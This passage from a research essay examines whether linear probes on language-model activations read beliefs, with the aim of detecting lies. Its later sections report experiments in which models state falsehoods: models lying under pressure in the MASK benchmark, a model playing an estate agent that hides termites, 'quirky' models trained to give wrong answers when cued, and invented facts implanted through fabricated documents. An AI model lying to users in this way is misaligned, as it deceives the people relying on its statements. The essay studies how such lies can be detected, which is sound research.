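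Orgad and colleagues then had each model answer the same question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the Mistral model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked Blaenavon, which is correct. Across all the trivia questions, using the probe to choose answers raised that model's accuracy from 63 to 71 per cent. On questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, accuracy rose from 11 to 53 per cent.

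The larger gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the questions were selected for the model's failures, and almost any change in method would help a little on those. The probe still did far better than picking one of the thirty answers at random, which was right 15 per cent of the time. But on questions the model mostly got right, taking its most common answer worked better than the probe (99 against 89 per cent). Choosing by probe also gave no overall gain on trivia for the version of Mistral without the extra training that makes a chatbot.

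The probes also failed to carry over between different kinds of tasks. A probe trained on trivia could help with other factual questions, but on unrelated tasks it rarely beat a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truth. An evaluator who trained a probe on capital cities would therefore have little reason to rely on it to check whether a model is describing its own conduct truthfully.

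### Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge

To say that a model knows more than it expresses, someone has to measure both in the same way. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, do this by ranking answers. For each question they collect correct and incorrect candidates, and use some method S to score them. The model's knowledge of the answer, according to S, is

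K = (number of pairs in which S scores the correct answer above the incorrect one) / (number of pairs),

where each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect candidate. An external method may use only the probabilities that the model gives to pieces of text, whereas an internal one may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

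One of their questions was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, making eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and by this measure K was 3/8. When the researchers showed the model each candidate and took the probability it gave to the word "True", K rose to 5/8. A linear probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, so K was 1.

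They repeated this for about 1,700 questions on four subjects, such as who wrote a book or married a certain person, with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model gave a thousand answers to each question, and another model marked them. A probe did better than all three external methods for every model and subject. Its average K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external method, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama.

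In about 7 per cent of cases, the model never gave a correct answer in a thousand attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. That would make it a kind of forgetting, the last explanation Gendler considers, rather than lying. The comparison is imperfect because a person usually notices that she can't find the word, whereas a model may confidently give a wrong answer.

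Ranking the answers correctly also doesn't amount to believing that the top one is true. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and every other answer less than 0.1. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would have labeled all six answers wrong, including the right ones. A probe that marked "BMW" false under those conditions wouldn't show that the model had rejected it in favor of another answer.

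The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the researchers could test only three, and they trained only the probe on labeled answers. A better way of reading the output probabilities might close some of the gap.

### A model that answered yes 1,200 times

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, yes or no. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by a single change, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered yes every time, but a linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

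Villuri and colleagues then checked the scores from which the model chooses its next word. The model says yes whenever the margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", is above zero. The margins were generally higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUC 0.89), but all of them were above zero, so the model always said yes. The scores tracked validity but were shifted too far toward "yes", which made the model look as if it knew the answers and wouldn't give them.

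Moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without using the activations. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, because it shifted the margins until about half were below zero. The bias didn't come from training the model to please users, since the version without that training also had it.

Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are uninformative. If the margin ranks the cases well, the model is miscalibrated and a new cut-off will help. If only the probe ranks them well, the information is concealed, meaning it is in the activations but doesn't reach the output. If neither ranks them well, there may be no information to find. They put the same small model in this third group when it had to track an ant over four to six moves on a grid, because the probe's AUC was 0.58 and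 the margin's was 0.54.

In the logic task, concealment shrank as models grew. The probe's lead over the margin was 0.076 for the smallest model, 0.010 for one with 4 billion parameters (essentially, its weights) and 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The 8-billion model had a different problem, which was that 113 of its 1,200 replies said neither yes nor no. This lowered its accuracy to 84.8 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent when it could choose only between the two words. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports a similar effect of format, in which probes still did better than chance when multiple-choice questions made a model's answers less accurate.

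Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier papers called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This plausibly explains GPT-J's 50.4 per cent on CREAK, though they didn't test GPT-J. It doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they compared rankings of answers, including one based on the model's own output, and moving a cut-off leaves a ranking unchanged. The tasks also differ. A logic problem supplies everything the model needs, but the model has to recall who wrote an obscure book, and recalled knowledge may more easily fail to reach the output.

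Villuri and colleagues also had models write out conclusions and trained probes to tell which were correct. A baseline that used only ten visible features of the text, such as its length, did at least as well as the probes. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so the errors were visible in the text itself. This is a warning for studies in which models write their own answers, but it is less of a worry for Orgad and colleagues' choice between "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon", where both answers are well-formed names.

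Evidence on larger models is thin. The closest result from 2026, in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, concerns grammar. The paper compares the grammatical knowledge reflected in a model's probabilities with its answers to questions about grammar. In Google's Gemma 3 models, before any chatbot training, the gap for the best-represented languages fell from 0.473 with 1 billion parameters to 0.070 with 27 billion. Both measures use the model's output, so this isn't a test of probes, but it fits the pattern of larger models expressing more of what they have learned. We don't know whether the pattern holds for truth in the biggest commercial models, and outsiders can't record the activations needed to find out.

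### What one mismatch proves

If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question and the probe's answer is no, exactly one of them is right. On BoolQ, GPT-J's probe was 0.7 points more accurate than its query. If the two disagreed on 20 of every 100 questions (an invented figure), the probe would be right on about 10.35 of those and the query on 9.65. The probe would be right in 52 per cent of disagreements, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing from a single one. On CREAK, the probe was 20.6 points more accurate. If the two disagreed on 40 of every 100 questions, the probe would be right in about 76 per cent of disagreements.

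A more accurate probe would make the mismatch better evidence that the statement is false. But the evaluator could have learned that from an encyclopedia, and a finding of deception requires evidence that the model believed the statement was false. The mismatch does indicate that the activations probably contained information that could have corrected the answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that even this claim is too strong, because internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether what it says is true. If so, a probe might give similar readings for a model recalling a popular myth and one recalling a fact.

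The evaluator can at least check for simpler causes by seeing whether the probe and the answer are both confident, whether the output scores already favor the truth, and whether a few worked examples or a different format remove the mismatch. If they do, the most likely explanation is a badly placed cut-off, though a model with a reason to give false answers might also change its answers when the prompt changes. If the mismatch remains, the model's answer doesn't reflect something that its activations contain. To call the answer a lie, she would still have to show that the probed state is a belief and that the model contradicted it in order to mislead.

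## Negated sentences: whether a probe reads belief or association

A probe that reads what a model believes and labels "Sydney is the capital of Australia" false should label "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran this test on probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and most failed.

Levinstein and Herrmann began by rebuilding Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b. They took activations from three late layers, trained ten probes for each layer and topic, and kept the most accurate. Hardly any of the training statements contained a "not".

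They then made negated versions of the statements on two topics, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50 per cent. These were the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
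| Negated facts, no negations in training | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, some negations in training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies, no negations in training | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, some negations in training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

Probes trained without negated sentences did worse than chance on them in five of six cases. Other probes' training data included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but their accuracy on the negated facts was only about 60 per cent at best. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences, rather than a representation of truth.

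Burns and colleagues' method, which replaces labels with a consistency requirement, did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on pairs of a statement and its negation, and its accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent. At one layer the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, whether or not they were true, so it had only learned to detect the "not". The method's formula still gives such a probe an almost perfect score, because 0.99 and 0.01 add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. Burns and colleagues' adjustment for this problem didn't work on these sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better adjustment might work, but they think consistency is too weak a requirement anyway, because things other than truth also meet it. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both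 also add up to 1.

### "Not" on a bottle and "not" in a sentence

Levinstein and Herrmann don't discuss alief, but their result resembles the reaction to Rozin's "not sodium cyanide" label. Gendler thought the label activated the associations of "cyanide" despite the "not". Adding "not" to the label should reverse a belief about what is in the bottle.

As a rough comparison, a probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated fact whenever it was right about the original, so it would score about 18 per cent, while one that handled "not" perfectly would score about 82. The probes trained without negations scored between 37 and 41, which suggests that "not" affected their outputs but often failed to reverse them. Rozin's subjects were also somewhat less reluctant when the label included "not". The results for companies fit this pattern less well because they are closer to chance.

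In Rozin's study the subjects themselves reacted to the label, whereas the probe is a separate instrument that the researchers fitted to sentences with almost no negations. LLaMA's activations may have encoded the "not" in a form that the probe was not trained to detect.

### A direction that heeds "not" and one that doesn't

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found some support for this. A linear probe that they trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics, while one they trained only on affirmative statements failed on negations. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. They describe the activation vector a for a statement as approximately

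a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for statements on the topic, τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P is "polarity-sensitive", pointing from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues estimated both by finding the vectors that best fit the activations for labeled statements.

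In an affirmative sentence p is always 1, so the two directions always change together and a probe trained only on such sentences can't separate them. It learns a mixture. To see what happens next, suppose that t_G and t_P are at right angles, that their lengths are 1 and 1.5, and that the probe has learned w = t_G + t_P. (These numbers are invented.) Then t_G·t_G is 1, t_P·t_P is 2.25, and t_G·t_P is 0. After subtracting μ, the scores are:

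| Sentence | Activation | Score with w = t_G + t_P | Score with w = t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy (true) | t_G + t_P | 3.25 | 1 |
| Rome is in France (false) | −t_G − t_P | −3.25 | −1 |
| Rome is not in France (true) | t_G − t_P | −1.25 | 1 |
| Rome is not in Italy (false) | −t_G + t_P | 1.25 | −1 |

The probe classifies a sentence as true if its score is above zero. The mixed probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. It gives "Rome is not in France" a score of −1.25, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.22. A probe that uses t_G alone classifies all four correctly. The mixed probe makes these errors because t_P is longer than t_G. If both had a length of 1, it would give every negated sentence a score of zero, and if t_P were shorter than t_G, it would classify them correctly. Real activations also vary in many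 other ways, so one would expect such a mixture to produce accuracies somewhat below or near 50 per cent, like those in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment.

In Meta's LLaMA3-8B, the score along t_G ranked true statements above false ones with an AUC of 0.98. It also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for German translations. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from other families. A classifier they built on t_G was 93.9 per cent accurate on topics left out of its training.

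But an ordinary linear probe was just as accurate (94.6 per cent) when its training set included equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Including some negations helped Levinstein and Herrmann little, but their negated statements all came from one topic and made up only about 3 per cent of the training set, which is probably too few to train a probe to ignore t_P. They also used a different model and a more complicated probe, so the comparison isn't exact.

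Activations vary along t_P with the product τ·p, which is 1 whenever the sentence would be true with any "not" deleted. "Rome is not in Italy" is false, but t_P marks it the same way as "Rome is in Italy", as if registering only that Rome and Italy belong together. Bürger and colleagues don't compare this to alief, but t_P behaves much as Gendler thought people's reaction to the poison label did, while t_G behaves more like a belief. If the comparison holds, one set of activations contains both an alief-like and a belief-like representation. But the resemblance may be superficial. To judge whether Rome is not in France, a model might first work out whether Rome is in France and then reverse the answer, in which case t_P would only be an intermediate step.

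Two directions may not fully capture how the model represents truth either. When Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it no longer worked on other topics. So some features seem to correlate with truth only within a subject.

Bürger and colleagues also tested their classifier on lies that a model had produced. In one of 26 scenarios, LLaMA3-8B played an estate agent who badly needed to sell a house with hidden termites. When the buyer asked about bugs, it replied that it knew of none. In a second version, the house had no termites, so the same kind of reply was honest. The classifier had been trained only on simple factual statements, but it was about 94 per cent accurate on 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary linear probe.

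The house and the termites don't exist, so the agent's reply is false only within the story. A novelist also keeps track of what is true in her story without believing it. The classifier may therefore detect what is true according to the prompt. That would help catch some lies, but it isn't quite the same as detecting a belief about the world.

### What a belief-like state has to do

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because they think its behavior reveals too little about its beliefs. An economist can find out what a person believes by paying her for good predictions, but nobody can really pay a language model, and money might not motivate it even if they could.

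Accuracy requires the verdicts a probe reads from the model's state to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to check than truth.

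Current probes meet this criterion well, with figures of 80 per cent and above, but probes for properties other than truth can produce the same figures. Researchers have to test probes on settled questions, such as where cities are, because they can't confidently label "Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". On settled questions, what is true is also widely believed, easy to look up and socially acceptable to say, so a probe for any of these properties would do well. It might even do better than a probe for truth if some labels are wrong. For example, Azaria and Mitchell labeled as true the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but debatable.

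A probe that has learned to detect what most people believe can produce false findings of deception. If a model contradicts a popular myth, the probe might mark its statement false, and an evaluator who trusted the probe would then accuse the model of lying when it had told the truth.

Requiring coherence partly addresses this. The state should respect logic and probability, so a high degree of belief in a statement should mean a low one in its negation, and rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the degree of belief the same. The same probe should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Levinstein and Herrmann's own probes failed this requirement badly. Bürger and colleagues' t_G does much better, since it still separates true from false when a sentence contains "not", and it also works on statements joined by "and"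 or "or" and on statements in German.

Uniformity requires a probe to work across subjects, so that one trained on sentences about cities can also show what a model believes about, say, a job applicant. The evidence is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. Bürger and colleagues found a general direction that works for both kinds of sentence, but Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of task worked poorly on others.

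Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity matters largely because it is useful to researchers. If a model tracked the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, they would agree that it had beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation. A person whose brain stored facts about cities and numbers differently would still believe that Rome is in Italy and that seven is more than two. So a lack of uniformity is a good reason to distrust a probe on a new subject, but a weaker reason to deny that the model has beliefs about it.

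### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

The criterion of use requires the state to help determine what the model says, as a belief would. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate why this matters with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can make accurate forecasts by reversing them. Those forecasts come entirely from the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys stocks according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate information from a model's activations that the model doesn't believe or use in determining what it says.

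To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change its activations, as they did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and shifted the activations along a truth direction as the models processed each statement. They could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used labeled question-and-answer pairs to find directions linked to correct answers in LLaMA and two related models. They then shifted the activations in those directions while the models were answering, to make the answers more truthful.

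Other states fail this kind of test even though probes read them well. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences generated by a process with hidden states, where the best way to predict the next item is to track the probability of each hidden state. A linear probe could recover those probabilities from the activations of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. But intervening on the activations, even by replacing the whole vector, did not change the model's predictions as expected. The paper calls this "decodability without causal use".

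A successful intervention can also mislead. Marks and Tegmark asked the model whether a statement was true, so an intervention that changed the answer might have changed what the model represents as true, or only made it more likely to say "true". A belief should also pass Levy's inference test, and a true-or-false question covers only a small part of that test.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out a related difficulty, which is that a model's use of a true belief is harder to predict than its use of grammatical number. If researchers edit a word's representation from singular to plural, the model should choose "are" over "is". But true beliefs help both someone who wants to tell the truth and someone who wants to deceive, and those two people say different things.

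In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria. They used linear probes on whole activation vectors and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. Accuracy was strong in large models, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, so uniformity depended partly on the researchers' choice of training data. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

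This is the best evidence so far that a probed state can be more than a passive trace that carries information. Moderate coherence may be enough to explain how a model usually gets its facts right. It may not be enough to support an accusation of lying, because that concerns a single statement, and the probe's classification of that statement may be one of those that change with the wording.

### States a model can put into words

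On the pro-judgment view, it matters whether a model could report its probed state if asked. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) offers a way to investigate this.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in an activation vector h at one layer would affect the vector h_final that determines the model's next word, at that point in the text or later. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

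J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying an activation vector by J and then applying the model's usual procedure for choosing a word gives a ranked list of words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to say. Averaging across texts matters because a representation might affect a word in one text for some incidental reason. The J-space is the part of the activations made up of a few such word-linked directions.

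In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers suppressed a model's J-space and found that the model could still speak fluently and understand its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning. The paper compares the contents of the J-space to an image that comes to mind, which a person can describe, and the model's other processing to the brain activity that adjusts her posture without her noticing. The J-space sometimes also contained words that conflicted with the text, such as "BUT" when the researchers wrote the opening of a reply that went against a model's preferences.

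A truth direction could lie inside the J-space or outside it. If words such as "false" or "wrong" ranked high in the lens whenever a probe contradicted a model's answer, the model could put the probed state into words and reason with it. The mismatch would then look more like that of Gendler's card player, who knows what is in his hand. A state outside the J-space might resemble the linguist's unconscious rule of grammar, which affects her speech but isn't available to her reasoning.

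The test would not be conclusive. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as imperfect, partly because it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and "not the capital of Australia" is several tokens. A disposition to say a word on average is also weaker than a readiness to give the right answer when asked. And a reportable state could still be an alief, since the visitor to the glass walkway can say that it feels like a cliff.

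### Which side is the alief?

None of these studies uses Gendler's term "alief". When a probe's reading and the model's answer don't match, the probed state could be the belief and the state behind the answer the alief, or the reverse.

On the first mapping, the probed state is the belief and the answer is something like a trained habit. Gendler counts habitual responses as aliefs, and language models learn many habits from text, such as following "Sting" with "police". If a probe along t_G classifies "Sting is a police officer" as false, it reads a state that accounts for "not" and is often more accurate than the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark's interventions suggest that such a state can also influence the model's output.

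A model's versions of Gendler's four signs of belief, such as bets and inferences, are all outputs. If they all agree with the answer "yes, Sting is a police officer", the supposed belief has none of the effects by which Gendler recognizes beliefs. To make the first mapping plausible, an evaluator would have to find that the probed state affects other outputs. For example, a model might say that Sting is a police officer but never suggest him when asked who should investigate a burglary.

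The second mapping treats the answer as the expression of belief and the probed state as the alief. Smolin and Wilder provide some support for it, since they conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models do, at least in the settings they studied. The mapping is most convincing when the probe mishandles "not". Suppose a model says that Rome is not in France and the mixed probe gives the sentence −1.25. The model is right, and the probe has detected that "Rome" and "France" don't belong together. This mismatch is not evidence that the model is lying, just as the visitor's trembling is not evidence that she is insincere.

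But the second mapping doesn't fit a probe that reads t_G. The state it reads reverses when "not" is added to a sentence and stays the same when the sentence is translated into German, so it follows the sentence's meaning, whereas Gendler thought aliefs depended on wording.

Neither mapping holds for every mismatch, but negation can help an evaluator choose between them. She could ask the model to judge both "Sting is a police officer" and "Sting is not a police officer". If it accepts the first and rejects the second, it is at least consistent, and may have a false belief. If it accepts both, its answers probably follow the association between "Sting" and "police". She should also try "Sting is a dentist", because some models answer yes to everything. She could run the same sentences through the probe. If the probe's verdict reverses under negation but the answers don't, that would favor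 the first mapping. The opposite result would favor the second. If both reverse correctly but still contradict each other, she has found two belief-like states, and the case looks more like Lewis's fragmented beliefs about Nassau Street than like alief.

### What the analogy leaves out

Gendler's aliefs include a feeling and a readiness to move. A model may have a counterpart to the readiness, since the J-lens measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to produce a word. We have much less reason to think it has a counterpart to the feeling. Gurnee and colleagues found that emotion words such as "panic" could appear in the J-space without appearing in the model's text. But representing panic isn't the same as feeling it, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

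The readiness matters because an alief, like a belief, affects behavior. If intervening on a probed state changes nothing a model does, as in OLMo-2-1B, the state is neither a belief nor an alief. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that the model uses the state, whichever mapping she prefers.

The other large difference is that researchers choose what a probe detects. The visitor trembles without anyone having labeled walkways "safe" and "dangerous", but a probe reads whichever property its labels mark, if the activations carry that information. Researchers who label sentences by whether they are true hope to find something like belief. If they instead labeled them by whether they would be true without the "not", they could find t_P in the same activations, and it would look like association. The two sets of labels are identical for affirmative sentences, so an evaluator who doesn't know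 whether a probe was trained on enough negated sentences can't tell whether it reads something like belief or something like association.

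## Models pressed, instructed or trained to state falsehoods

When a probe's reading conflicts with a model's answer about whether Sting is a police officer, an evaluator has only those two pieces of evidence, and either could reflect the model's belief. Researchers get a third by causing the falsehood themselves. They train a model to answer wrongly when given a cue, put it under pressure, teach it a false fact or assign it a role, and can then compare its false statement with what it says about the same subject at other times.

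### Right for Alice, wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They made 96 of these "quirky" models by training each of eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of questions. The errors follow rules, so they resemble real mistakes more than random noise. For example, the models learn to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 41 + 26 = 77, and to take the largest city in a region for its capital, such as New York City instead of Albany.

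The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe by its AUC and compared it with two others. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers set a floor, and one trained on the right answers to Alice's prompts set a ceiling. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The best method, which read the activations for each question with both possible answers attached, recovered 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it still recovered about three quarters of the gap.

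The right answer was therefore usually present in the activations when the model gave the wrong one. But probes trained to predict Bob's answers from his prompts also tended to predict them from Alice's, even though the model answered Alice's correctly. That is not a good reason to think the model believes Bob's answers, so a probe's success can't by itself show which answer the model believes.

Probes on the middle layers usually still indicated the right answer, but those on later layers sometimes switched to the answer the model was about to give. An evaluator who probed only a late layer might therefore conclude that the model believed its error.

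Some of these models also probably don't state falsehoods. In at least four of the twelve sets, the prompt asks what Bob thinks, for example whether he thinks a certain city is a capital. If Bob confuses capitals with large cities, answering "yes" for New York City correctly reports his opinion. In the arithmetic sets, the name follows the sum, and the model's "True" could be its own answer or one given as Bob. The experiment is good evidence that a model can retain the right answer while giving another, but it doesn't show a model trying to mislead anyone.

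### The MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to ordinary lying by giving models a reason to say something false. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). For each example, a person wrote a "pressure prompt" in which telling the truth would conflict with another goal. The model might have to write a press statement or a grant proposal that would look better with a false figure.

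The researchers took the model's statement from its reply to the pressure prompt. To find its belief, they asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the answer was yes or no, they added two indirect questions about related details. A second language model worked out which answer each reply supported, and a program compared the results. The researchers counted the statement as a lie if it contradicted the belief. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, they recorded the model as having no belief and didn't count its statement as a lie. They also kept evasive replies separate from lies.

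Defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes separates honesty from accuracy. If a model consistently puts the poverty rate below 5 per cent but gives the correct figure under pressure, it has lied, like Sartre's prisoner, who told his captors something he believed was false but that turned out to be true.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 33.4 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe current models.

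Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The method may account for part of the lower honesty scores, because a model can count as lying only if it answers consistently under neutral questioning, and larger models did so more often. A model that contradicts itself gets no credit for accuracy, but its honesty score doesn't fall.

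The checks improve on asking once because they make it less likely that the model merely formed a different opinion in a different conversation, which Smolin and Wilder found to be common. Like any method that relies on asking, they can't catch a model that repeats its lie under neutral questioning. The automatic labels agreed with people's labels on 86.4 per cent of 150 sample cases, so they are good enough to rank models but are weak evidence about any single statement.

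As further support, the researchers then asked GPT-4o, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had told the truth. Excluding evasive replies, its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4o might have had some access to its earlier state, or it might have reread the conversation and noticed a false statement, as anyone who knew the facts could.

Ren and colleagues adopt the traditional definition of lying, but they build the intention to deceive into their scenarios rather than test for it, by choosing ones in which the false statement could plausibly mislead somebody. In some examples the model addresses the person it would deceive. In others it writes something that a user could send to the public, and the user may know that it is false. In these cases the model is like a speechwriter, who may share the blame for the deception but hasn't lied to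 the politician who asked for the speech.

### Taking away the reason

When a model states a falsehood under pressure in MASK, it contradicts that statement once the researchers ask about the same fact without the pressure. This makes it like Gendler's card player, who stops looking gloomy once the hand is over. It is unlike her visitor to the glass walkway, who gains nothing by trembling and would probably go on trembling if someone offered her money to stop.

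An evaluator can test why a model says something false by removing the incentive or instruction to say it and asking about the same subject again. If the model still calls Sting a police officer, an association or a false belief is the more likely explanation. If it stops, it was probably responding to the incentive or instruction. The test can't distinguish lying from obedience, because a model that writes whatever its prompt asks for would also stop when the prompt changed.

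The quirky models are harder to classify. The name "Bob" offers them no reward, and they acquired their response to it by repetition, much as people acquire habitual aliefs. Removing the name removes the error, just as stepping off the walkway ends the trembling. But the visitor's alief interferes with her attempt to cross, and it isn't clear that a quirky model is trying to do anything that Bob's answer interferes with.

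### Probes for deception, and readings that follow the conversation

A truth probe classifies statements, whereas a deception probe is trained on examples of honest and deceptive behavior to classify what the speaker is doing. If a model repeats a myth in good faith, an ideal truth probe would mark the statement false, but an ideal deception probe would not flag it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) studied deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, and Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) produced *Liars' Bench* to evaluate lie detectors for language models. Deception probes depend on their labels as much as truth probes do. If every deceptive example came from a model instructed to lie, the probe might learn to detect the instruction and could then miss lies told for other reasons.

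Even a probe that works well on isolated sentences may give different readings in the course of a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on yes-or-no questions, each paired with both answers. For a set of questions, they calculated

margin = sum of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q and a⁻ the incorrect one. The margin is positive if the probe generally rates correct answers as more factual.

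In a simple trial, the user told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of the real answer to every question. After a few examples the margin became negative, so the probe was rating falsehoods as factual. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained new probes on examples that included opposite-day prompts, to find a direction that tracked the facts regardless of the instruction.

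These better probes still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it praised the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions on those subjects but had hardly changed for questions about basic science. Replaying a script the model hadn't written had a similar effect. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story about a conscious model had much less effect, apparently because it was plainly a story.

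Lampinen and colleagues think the changes reflect the role the model is playing, not a change in what it knows or believes. They warn that a lie detector based on such a direction would misclassify some statements. If the model calls itself a god, the probe may classify that claim as true, and an evaluator would see no mismatch. In the quirky models, by contrast, the right answer could still be read from the activations while the models gave Bob's answers. The two studies used different models, prompts and subjects, so it isn't clear what explains the contrast.

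### Facts that researchers implanted

To tell an honest error from a lie, an evaluator needs to know whether the model believes the falsehood or only recites it. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of implanting invented facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote convincing system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. They edited the weights that seem to store a particular fact. They also trained the model on 40,000 fabricated documents that treated the invented fact as true, such as news articles and textbooks, along with the same number of ordinary web pages.

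The researchers judged the depth of the resulting belief by how widely the model used it, how well it survived challenges, and whether the model represented it internally in the same way as things it already knows. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how widely the model used this fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the belief, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or they had another model argue against the belief for four turns.

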